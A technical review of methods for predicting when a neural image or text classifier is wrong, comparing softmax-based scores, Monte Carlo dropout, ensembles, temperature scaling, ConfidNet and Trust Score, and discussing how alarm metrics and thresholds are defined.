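# Predicting when a neural classifier is wrong: ConfidNet, SelfOracle, DISSECTOR and related methods, and how to compare them fairly

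## What a failure predictor does and how its alarms are counted

A failure predictor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and estimates, for each new input, whether the network's answer is wrong. These networks are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. Even a very accurate classifier makes some mistakes, and a wrong label has the same form as a right one. If the failure predictor raises an alarm, the surrounding system can set the answer aside and do something safer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) gives the examples of a self-driving car that turns on its warning lights and slowly stops, and a diagnostic system that passes a medical image to a doctor.

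*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces the option to abstain to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, which predates deep learning. Machine-learning papers mostly call the task failure prediction, failure detection or misclassification detection. Software engineers prefer the term "supervisor", though Weiss and Tonella also list monitoring, prediction validation, input validation and misbehavior prediction. This report calls any such predictor a "monitor".

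### The classifier and its probabilities

A deep classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the later layers respond to increasingly complex features of the input. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

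$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The classifier's prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

Softmax probabilities can change sharply when a logit changes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67%. Raising its logit from 2 to 4 while leaving the others alone increases that probability to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of classifiers' high-confidence mistakes to the fast-growing exponential. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. Although softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, the formula doesn't ensure that they equal the chance that the answer is right.

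Developers usually divide their labeled data into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set held back for the final measurement. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021), for example, divides CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes, into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The paper's smallest network, an eight-layer ConvNet, labeled 80.45% of the test images correctly, leaving 1,955 errors for a monitor to find.

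### From a score to an alarm

A failure predictor, or monitor, works with a classifier that is already trained. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) explicitly aims to identify when the classifier's answer may be wrong, rather than to make the classifier more accurate. For each new, unlabeled input $x$, the monitor computes a confidence score $g(x)$, which should be high for right predictions and low for wrong ones. If $g(x)$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the system uses the prediction. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm.

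The simplest choice of $g(x)$ is the MSP, but the score can be any number that ranks predictions usefully, such as a distance or the number of layers whose predictions match the final one.

Whether an alarm is correct depends on the classifier as well as the input. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas et al., 2022) defines a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and a perfect monitor as one that raises an alarm on everything outside that scope. A second network with different weights or another architecture will probably have a different scope, and a monitor that was perfect for the first network would then be imperfect for the second, even on the same pictures.

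### Counting the alarms

An alarm can be justified or not, and so can silence, which gives four outcomes:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| No alarm | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the classifier's errors that raise an alarm.
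- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of its right answers that raise an alarm.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and TPR.

The ConvNet actually made 1,955 errors and gave 8,045 right answers. Suppose, with invented alarm counts, that a monitor raises 1,500 alarms, 1,200 of them on errors. Raising the threshold produces more alarms, say 2,500, with 1,500 on errors. The last row below shows a useless monitor that raises an alarm every time.

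| Alarms | TP | FP | TPR | FPR | Precision | F1 | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 61.4% | 3.7% | 80.0% | 69.5% | 8.9% |
| 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 76.7% | 12.4% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,955 | 8,045 | 100% | 100% | 19.6% | 32.7% | none accepted |

At an FPR of 3.7%, one alarm in five is still false, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by about four to one. The first two rows have nearly the same F1, but the second monitor catches 300 more errors and raises 700 more false alarms. A clinic with enough doctors to check the extra alarms might well prefer the second monitor, but it would make a car that pulls over at every alarm unusable. F1 doesn't show which monitor is better for a given use, and it also changes with the classifier's error rate.

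Plain accuracy would be an even worse measure, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is "correct" on 80.45% of these images. Xiao and colleagues also trained a ConvNet on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it got 99.36% right. The same monitor would be 99.36% accurate there while catching no errors. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel use scores computed over all thresholds instead of accuracy.

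All the figures above treat a wrong prediction as the positive case, but many papers do the reverse. Jaeger and colleagues formally define a true positive as a right prediction that the system accepts. Under that definition, the same 1,500 alarms in the first row give a precision of 91.1%, a TPR of 96.3% and an F1 of 93.6%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses terms such as "true accepts" and "false accepts" instead of "positive" and "negative". These terms are clearer, but the paper calculates recall by dividing the accepted right answers by all the inputs from the familiar distribution, including those that the classifier got wrong. This gives the same alarms an F1 of 83.7%. The F1 for one set of alarms can therefore be reported as 69.5%, 83.7% or 93.6%, depending on the definitions used.

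This has already caused some confusion. Xiao and colleagues say their results for ConfidNet differ from those in the original paper by Corbière and colleagues because that paper counts correct predictions as positive. This is at most a partial explanation, because AUPR-Error, the score Corbière and colleagues mainly rely on, counts errors as positive.

Researchers disagree on how to choose the threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, which is to score a set of labeled examples, sort them by score, compute F1 at every possible threshold and keep the threshold with the highest F1. Xiao and colleagues chose thresholds for two of the rival methods they tested by the best F1 on validation data. Weiss and Tonella object that the errors a system will meet in use are unknown in advance, so any available examples of them may be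 unrepresentative. They instead choose a tolerable false alarm rate and use the threshold that gives that rate on the validation set.

The objection has some experimental support. When Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds by F1, the resulting monitor rejected every test input in 116 of 864 experiments. They attribute this to imbalanced tuning data, and a simple calculation supports the explanation. If 80% of the tuning examples are errors, raising an alarm on every input gives an F1 of 89%. They then tried balancing the data, and also replacing F1 with the geometric mean of the TPR and the share of correct predictions accepted.

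### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and calibration

Two other tasks look so much like error prediction that papers often run them together with it.

The first is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A picture of a frog is out of distribution for a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, and any answer the classifier gives will be wrong. But a classifier can still be right about unfamiliar images of classes it knows, and it can be wrong about familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector of brightened images would raise an alarm on all of them, although the network classified about four in five correctly. The same detector would raise no alarms on the original images, although the network got 6.3%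 of them wrong. One of these errors, which an error predictor should catch, is an ordinary frog that the network labeled a ship even though it had trained on frogs.

Researchers disagree about which inputs failure prediction should cover. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, restrict it to inputs from the familiar distribution. Guérin and colleagues count any wrong prediction, whether or not the input is familiar. The wider definition seems better for a monitor in real use, since a wrong answer does the same damage wherever the input came from.

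A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so a classifier can be calibrated without indicating which 20 are wrong. If the ConvNet gave every test image a confidence of 80.45%, equal to its accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated on that test set but useless as a failure predictor, because all 10,000 scores would be the same. Halving every score of a good monitor would ruin its calibration but keep the scores in the same order, so halving the alarm threshold too would produce the same alarms. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that a system that only accepts or rejects predictions needs good ranking but not calibration.

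Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for calibration and for out-of-distribution detection made it harder to separate right predictions from wrong ones. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (October 2026) reports that out-of-distribution methods that measure distances in a network's inner features consistently do worse than the MSP at predicting errors.

### Two literatures and four places to look

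Machine-learning and software-engineering researchers developed failure predictors largely separately. In machine learning, Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on digits, small pictures of objects and road scenes. Three of their four scores summarize performance over all thresholds, and the fourth is the FPR at a TPR of 95%, so they never had to choose a threshold for deployment. In software engineering, Xiao and colleagues reported TPR, FPR and F1 at one chosen threshold, and added recordings from two self-driving networks to the usual image sets. The two fields still overlapped, since Xiao and colleagues compared ConfidNet with two methods from software engineering.

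Machine learning research is also divided. Jaeger and colleagues count four separate fields within it whose stated aim is to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. In March 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that most work still treats out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction as independent problems.

It is more useful to sort the methods by where they look for signs of error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) divides external monitors into those that examine the network's input, its internal representation or its output. For failure predictors, it helps to add a fourth group, learned judges.

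Monitors of the output use almost only the softmax probabilities; the MSP is the standard example. A learned judge is a second network trained to score the first one's predictions. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes a line of such work and gives ConfidNet as its example. This group overlaps with the next, because ConfidNet takes its input from the classifier's own late features. Monitors of the inner layers compare the network's intermediate computations with its final answer. DISSECTOR does this with small extra classifiers attached to several layers. SelfChecker, by Xiao and colleagues, does it by estimating how closely each layer's activations resemble those of each class in training.

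Finally, a monitor can examine the input alone. SelfOracle trains an autoencoder on familiar data to compress an input and then reconstruct it, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. It predicts errors by detecting unfamiliar inputs, so its score for a picture does not depend on which label the classifier chose.

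## The view that the classifier's own probabilities are enough

The monitor that requires the least extra computation uses only the softmax probabilities the classifier has already computed, and raises an alarm when they indicate low confidence.

There is also a theoretical argument for using the MSP. If the softmax gave the true probability of each class for every input, the MSP would equal the probability that the prediction is right, and no other score computed from the same input could rank predictions better on average. Training pushes the network toward the true probabilities because cross-entropy, the usual loss, is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match them. A second network or an analysis of the inner layers can therefore help only to the extent that the softmax probabilities are inaccurate.

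The classifier's probabilities are certainly inaccurate, as the 91% average for random noise shows, but ten years of attempts to do better suggest that these errors often don't spoil a monitor's alarms. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that in careful evaluations elaborate alternatives have rarely beaten scores based on these probabilities. *ViLU* (2025) found that the maximum softmax score did better than some more complex methods even for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

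### Four scores from one list of probabilities

The MSP uses only the largest probability, but three other common scores use more of the classifier's probabilities. In the table, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, and the last two columns show each score for two invented predictions.

| Score | Formula | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
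| MSP | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.54 | 0.50 |

High entropy and high DeepGini indicate low confidence, so a monitor negates them to get a confidence score. For the first prediction, DeepGini is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

The MSP and the margin rank the first of these two predictions as more trustworthy, while entropy and DeepGini rank the second higher because it assigns zero probability to the third class. With only two classes, all four scores depend only on $p_{(1)}$ and always rank inputs in the same order.

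Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) designed *DeepGini* for a slightly different purpose, sorting unlabeled test inputs so that people would label the likely errors first. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities will differ, and it is largest when all classes are equally probable. Feng and colleagues regard entropy as almost equivalent and prefer their own score partly because it needs no logarithms. DeepGini isn't the chance of an error. If the probabilities in the first column were true, the prediction would be wrong 40% of the time, but the DeepGini score is 54%.

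Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on 10,000 handwritten digits with LeNet-5, a small network. DeepGini scored 0.984, and the best rival scored 0.658. The measure they used, after rescaling, is the same as failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5, so 0.984 is very good. But all the rivals scored inputs by which neurons the inputs activated, so the result doesn't show that DeepGini is better than the MSP.

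### Averaging over many predictions

All four scores come from a single run of the network. Two well-known methods process the input several times, with some variation, and use the spread of the outputs as a further sign of uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on a training technique. With dropout, each neuron's output is set to zero with some fixed probability at every training step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Developers normally switch dropout off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, in which a model keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. To make use of this, the monitor leaves dropout on:

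1. Run the input through the network with a random set of neurons switched off, and record the softmax probabilities.
2. Repeat this, say, 20 times, with a new random set each time.
3. Average the 20 lists. The class with the highest average is the prediction.
4. Compute a confidence score from the average or from the spread.

The simplest score is the average probability of the chosen class. The variation ratio is the share of runs whose top class differs from the overall prediction. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of each run's probabilities. It measures disagreement between runs, which a single run can't reveal. For example, two runs that both give (0.6, 0.4) have the same average as two runs that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), so the MSP of the average is 0.6 for both pairs. The mutual information is 0 for the first pair and about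 0.2 for the second.

Deep ensembles get their variation from several networks with the same architecture, each trained on the same task from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. At run time, every network classifies the input, and the monitor averages their probabilities and computes the same scores as before.

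A 20-run dropout monitor needs no extra training if the network already has dropout layers, but it does 20 times the computation for each input. An ensemble of 20 networks does too, and it also takes 20 times the training and storage. The runs can happen in parallel, although Weiss and Tonella point out that a small device may not have the hardware for it. They found that about 20 runs or networks were enough for most scores. The variation ratio is an exception because with 20 runs it can change only in steps of 5 percentage points, so a developer may be unable to set a threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate.

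It is less clear how much the extra computation helps. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of network type and score by the harmonic mean of acceptance rate and accuracy on accepted inputs, using clean and corrupted images from digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Ensembles with the variation ratio came first, with an average rank of 2.83. The MSP of a single network averaged 6.22, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged between 6.11 and 7.33 depending on the score. Weiss and Tonella conclude that ensembles performed best overall and that single networks beat dropout. Both conclusions need some care, because ensembles with the other three scores averaged 6.08 to 7.61, about the same as a single network, and the best dropout result was also about the same as a single network's.

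An ensemble is also a different classifier, with its own errors. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was right 86% of the time and the single network 82%. With thresholds set for a false alarm rate of about 10%, each accepted 83% of the images, and accuracy on those was 94% for the ensemble (using average probabilities) and 89% for the single network (using the MSP). Based on these rounded figures, the monitors caught about 64% of the ensemble's errors and 49% of the single network's.

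Dropout did worse in a much larger study. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs consistently gave a lower failure AUROC than MSP without dropout. But the dropout version also used entropy instead of MSP as its score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

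### The baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel established the MSP as the standard baseline. They trained ordinary classifiers for images and text, divided each test set into right and wrong predictions, and measured how well the MSP alone separated the two groups.

They reported failure AUROC and AUPR-Error, which is the area under the curve of precision against TPR. AUPR-Error is roughly the average precision of the alarms over all thresholds. A monitor that assigns random scores gets an AUPR-Error equal to the classifier's error rate. All figures below are percentages.

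| Task | Error rate | Mean MSP of errors | Failure AUROC | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.69 | 86 | 97 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 80 | 93 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20.7 | 66 | 87 | 62 |
| IMDB film reviews, good or bad | 11.9 | 74 | 82 | 36 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.31 | 53 | 89 | 42 |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.53 | 77 | 89 | 35 |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.55 | 62 | 91 | 45 |
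| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.68 | 71 | 96 | 51 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.59 | 69 | 89 | 53 |

The MSP did far better than chance on every task, with networks ranging from a linear model of film reviews to a 40-layer image classifier. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring inputs by how far the probabilities are from uniform, which gave very similar results. This score is a constant minus the entropy, so it ranks inputs exactly as entropy does.

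A monitor with a failure AUROC of 93% can still leave someone with many false alarms to handle. The CIFAR-10 network made about 496 errors and gave 9,504 right answers. An AUROC of 93% means that, for an average error, 7% of the right answers, or about 665, have a lower MSP. That is more than the total number of errors, which explains how the same monitor can have an AUPR-Error of only 43%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the MSP as a baseline for other methods to beat. They also built a more elaborate detector, which used the network's reconstruction of its input, and it beat the MSP on several tasks. But those tasks all involved detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't report whether the detector was better at finding ordinary errors.

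### High probabilities on wrong answers

The main objection to this view is that networks are often wrong with high confidence. Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10. Of its wrong predictions, 75% had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) above 70%, and 63% had an MSP above 80%. They report similar results for other networks and datasets, and conclude that softmax probabilities are unreliable as a measure of confidence. This was part of their reason for building a monitor that uses the network's inner layers.

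The figures do show that the MSP can't be used as the literal probability that an answer is correct. A developer who used it that way might accept any answer with an MSP above 70%, and would then miss three-quarters of the errors. A threshold of 80% would still miss 63% of them.

But an alarm only needs probabilities that rank errors below right answers, and these don't have to be calibrated. If every error had a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.8 and every right answer had 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 would separate them perfectly, even though the network would be badly overconfident about its errors.

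Xiao and colleagues' two percentages leave out the MSP of the right answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of VGG-16's errors and 5% of its right answers fell below 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 would then give a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 5%. If half the right answers fell below 0.95 instead, the FPR would be 50% and the same threshold would be of little use. Their figures could hold exactly in either case, so they don't show whether thresholding the MSP works.

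In Hendrycks and Gimpel's table, errors on MNIST had the highest average MSP of all nine tasks, 86%, and MNIST also had the highest failure AUROC. Among the three image sets, the more confident the errors were, the better the MSP separated them from right answers. Presumably the right answers on the easier sets had even higher probabilities. A network's confidence when it is wrong is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to whether a monitor can find its errors.

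The ranking reply also has a limit, because it addresses the MSP's overconfidence but not the overlap between the scores of right and wrong predictions. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), the follow-up to the ConfidNet paper, plots both sets of scores for a CIFAR-10 network and finds that they overlap considerably. An error with an MSP of 0.999 has the same score as thousands of right answers, so no threshold can separate it from them. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* calls this a structural blind spot. Its remedy, which adds information from the network's inner features, helped most on weak networks and shifted data, and little where the MSP already ranked predictions well.

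Some causes of error are easier to see in the output than others. If a handwritten digit is halfway between a 1 and a 4, the classifier should divide the probability between those two classes, which the scores above measure. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, compared 16 monitors on several kinds of difficult input and found that softmax scores did well on ambiguous images. The monitors that were best at detecting ambiguity were worse at detecting unfamiliar, invalid and deliberately misleading images, and vice versa. High entropy doesn't identify the cause of the difficulty. They inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy and judged only 18 to be potentially ambiguous.

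### Temperature scaling and the order of inputs

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for modern networks, can lower probabilities that are too high. It divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The usual method, described in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), is to choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a fresh set of labeled examples. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy stay the same.

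For any classifier with more than two classes, the method can change the ranking of the confidence scores, so it may separate errors from right answers better. Corbière and colleagues dismissed it as a way to find errors because they thought it left the ranking unchanged. Their 2020 follow-up and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) repeat this mistake.

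The mistake is to confuse two orders. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one input. A monitor needs the order of different inputs by MSP, and that can change. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) had already made this distinction. Two inputs are enough to show it:

| Logits | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −10) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
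| (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.69 | 0.91 |

If the first prediction is wrong and the second is right, no threshold at $T = 1$ can flag the error without also raising a false alarm, but at $T = 0.5$ a threshold of 0.9 separates them. If the first is right and the second is wrong, changing $T$ from 1 to 0.5 makes error detection worse.

Writing the MSP in terms of the gaps between logits shows why this happens. If $g_j$ is the difference between the largest logit and the logit of another class $j$, then

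$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-g_j/T}}$$

When $T$ is very small, the class with the second-highest logit dominates the sum, so the MSP ranks inputs by the gap between the top two logits. When $T$ is very large, all the other classes count about equally, and the MSP ranks inputs by the average gap between the top logit and the others. The first input above has gaps of 1 and 13, and the second has two gaps of 1.5. The second input therefore has the higher MSP when $T$ is below about 0.72, and the first has the higher MSP when $T$ is above that. With two classes there is only one gap, so changing $T$ can't change the order, and Corbière and colleagues' claim holds.

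With more inputs, the order can change more than once as the temperature $T$ varies. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), an image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 ranks second of three at $T = 1$, first at $T = 0.3$ and last at $T = 3$.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) derives the same formula but says that temperature can help only with a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose scores are equal at some temperature. That seems too strong, because although two inputs may have equal scores at only one temperature, they stay in the new order over a whole range of values once $T$ passes it.

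Measurements of temperature scaling's effect also differ. Galil and colleagues found that it improved failure AUROC for most of their 523 ImageNet classifiers, and they describe the benefit as large. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three image networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly reduced the gap between the MSP's ranking and a perfect one. Ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. One possible reason for the difference is that ImageNet has ten times as many classes, so temperature scaling can change the weight of more rival classes.

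In Galil and colleagues' results, the classifiers whose AUROC improved with temperature scaling tended to have a fitted $T$ below 1, which means that their probabilities had been too low. Classifiers with a $T$ above 1 tended to get worse. This matters for the overconfidence objection because an overconfident network, like the VGG-16 that Xiao and colleagues describe, would normally need a $T$ above 1, so the temperature that corrects its probabilities may well damage its ranking. This isn't very surprising, since $T$ is usually fitted by minimizing cross-entropy, which doesn't directly measure how right and wrong answers are ordered.

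A developer who needs only alarms can tune the confidence score for ranking directly. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) does this by dividing each input's logits by a measure of their overall size, which works like a separate temperature for each input. The developer chooses the measure that most lowers the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. In the best case, a simple score reduced a normalized version of that average by 62%, using at most one labeled example per class. When the MSP ranks predictions badly, the cause may therefore be partly how the monitor computes its score from the logits, and a developer can check this before training a second network.

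## The view that confidence should be learned by a second network: ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues built ConfidNet, a second network that estimates a classifier's confidence, because they thought the MSP measures the wrong thing. They point out on their conference poster that when a classifier is wrong, the MSP is the probability of the wrong class. They propose instead using the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, which they call the true class probability (TCP).

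Suppose a network gives a picture of a frog a probability of 0.90 for "ship" and 0.05 for "frog". The MSP is 0.90, the same as for many right answers, but the TCP is 0.05. The TCP equals the MSP on every right answer and is lower on every error. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) plots the two scores against each other for a classifier of eye scans. Some of the classifier's errors had an MSP between about 0.5 and 0.8 and a TCP below about 0.3.

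The catch is that nobody knows the correct class at run time. ConfidNet therefore has to estimate TCP from the input.

### What TCP guarantees

Corbière and colleagues prove two facts about a classifier with $K$ classes:

- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right. The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so none of them can have a higher probability than the correct class.
- If TCP is below $1/K$, the prediction is wrong. The largest of $K$ numbers that add up to 1 is at least their average, $1/K$. The correct class has less than that, so some other class must have more.

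A TCP between these limits doesn't determine whether the prediction is right. With ten classes and a TCP of 0.3, for example, the prediction is right if the other nine classes have about 0.078 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6 and the other eight have 0.0125 each. The limits coincide when there are two classes, but with 1,000 classes they are 0.001 and 0.5.

Corbière and colleagues say that, in practice, correct and wrong predictions hardly overlap inside the gap. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* gives the counts for a small network on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs. The network misclassified 1,186 of 26,032 test images. TCP was below 1/10 for 500 of these errors and between 1/10 and 1/2 for the other 686. Only 206 correct predictions fell in that range. The MSP, in contrast, was above 1/2 for 857 of the errors.

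Ranking the images by their actual TCP gave an AUPR-Error of 98.93%, against 48.18% for the MSP. This difference is less impressive than it seems because computing TCP requires the correct label, and anyone who has the label can compare it with the prediction. The guarantees also apply only to the actual TCP, so an estimate of 0.6 from ConfidNet doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct. ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on these images was 50.72%, which closes about 5% of the gap between the MSP and the actual TCP.

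### How ConfidNet works

1. Train the classifier in the usual way and freeze its weights, so that its predictions can no longer change.
2. Run every labeled training image through the classifier and record the probability of the labeled class. This TCP is the target for that image.
3. Attach ConfidNet to the classifier's penultimate layer. ConfidNet is a stack of five dense layers, in which every neuron receives the whole output of the previous layer. It ends in a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
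4. Adjust ConfidNet's weights, and no others, to make its output $\hat c(x_n)$ as close as possible to the target on the $N$ training images:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\hat c(x_n) - \text{TCP}(x_n, y_n)\right)^2$$

5. Copy the encoder, which is the part of the classifier that feeds ConfidNet, and train the copy together with ConfidNet for a few more passes through the data. The classifier keeps the original encoder. Corbière and colleagues use a very low learning rate here and switch dropout off, so that the copy stays close to the original.
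6. At run time, pass each new input through both networks. The classifier supplies the label, and ConfidNet supplies the confidence score.

If the frog's target is 0.05 and ConfidNet outputs 0.90, the image adds 0.72 to the sum. A correctly classified image with a target of 0.99 and an output of 0.95 adds only 0.0016. Corbière and colleagues train ConfidNet for 100 passes over the training data and keep the version with the best AUPR-Error on validation data. For networks that label every pixel of an image, they replace ConfidNet's dense layers with small convolutions, which give each pixel its own score.

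Without step 5, ConfidNet adds only a few layers to the classifier's computation. With it, the system runs two encoders, which roughly doubles the computation. The second encoder seems to help a good deal on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the MSP had an AUPR-Error of 45.36%, ConfidNet without the second encoder had 46.44%, and the full version had 49.94%.

A learned score can use information that the four softmax scores don't. Those scores all give the same value to the probabilities (0.65, 0.34, 0.01) and (0.34, 0.65, 0.01), because they don't depend on which class has which probability. If a classifier often mistakes threes for nines but rarely makes the opposite mistake, ConfidNet can learn to give its predictions of nine a lower score. That score can still be too high. In one failure that Corbière and colleagues show, the classifier labeled a blurry 3 as a 9 with an MSP of 0.93, and ConfidNet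 lowered the score only to 0.74.

There is also a question about whether TCP is the best target. Squared error is lowest when the output equals the average target for inputs of that kind. If $q_k$ is the real chance that such an input belongs to class $k$, and $p_k$ is the classifier's probability for it, the average is

$$q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + \dots + q_K p_K$$

If the classifier's probabilities were correct, this would be the sum of their squares, or 1 minus the DeepGini score. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would then rank inputs exactly as DeepGini does, which is no better than ranking them by the MSP. But if the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, the sum is close to that class's $q_k$, which is the real chance that the prediction is right. So ConfidNet helps most when the classifier is badly overconfident.

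This also means that ConfidNet's output isn't necessarily calibrated, although *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes it as calibrated. In tests by Corbière and colleagues, ConfidNet reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22.37% to 15.61% on CIFAR-100 but increased it from 0.50% to 1.11% on SVHN. Temperature scaling reduced the CIFAR-100 gap to 5.16%.

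### Trust Score

The most direct rival in the original experiments was Trust Score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, had proposed a year earlier. It compares the classifier's answer with the labels of nearby training examples:

$$\text{Trust Score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

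The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. If the nearest example of the predicted class is 2 units away and the nearest example of any other class is 6 units away, the score is 3. If the distances are swapped, the score is 1/3, which suggests that the prediction may be wrong. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the fraction of each class's training examples that lie in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers. The distances can be between raw inputs or between the activations of an inner layer.

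Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a low Trust Score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. They note that this doesn't guarantee an error. Where the classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is often wrong, and the score can't identify those errors.

In the experiments in "To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier", Trust Score consistently beat the classifier's own confidence on five small standard datasets with few input features. It helped little or not at all on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the paper describes the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Corbière and colleagues suggest that distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions. Trust Score also has to store and search the training examples, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the dataset is large, whereas ConfidNet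 needs its training data only during training.

### The original results

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on six classifiers, mostly with the same architectures that Jiang and colleagues used. They compared it with the MSP, Trust Score and Monte Carlo dropout. For Monte Carlo dropout, they averaged 100 runs and used entropy as the score.

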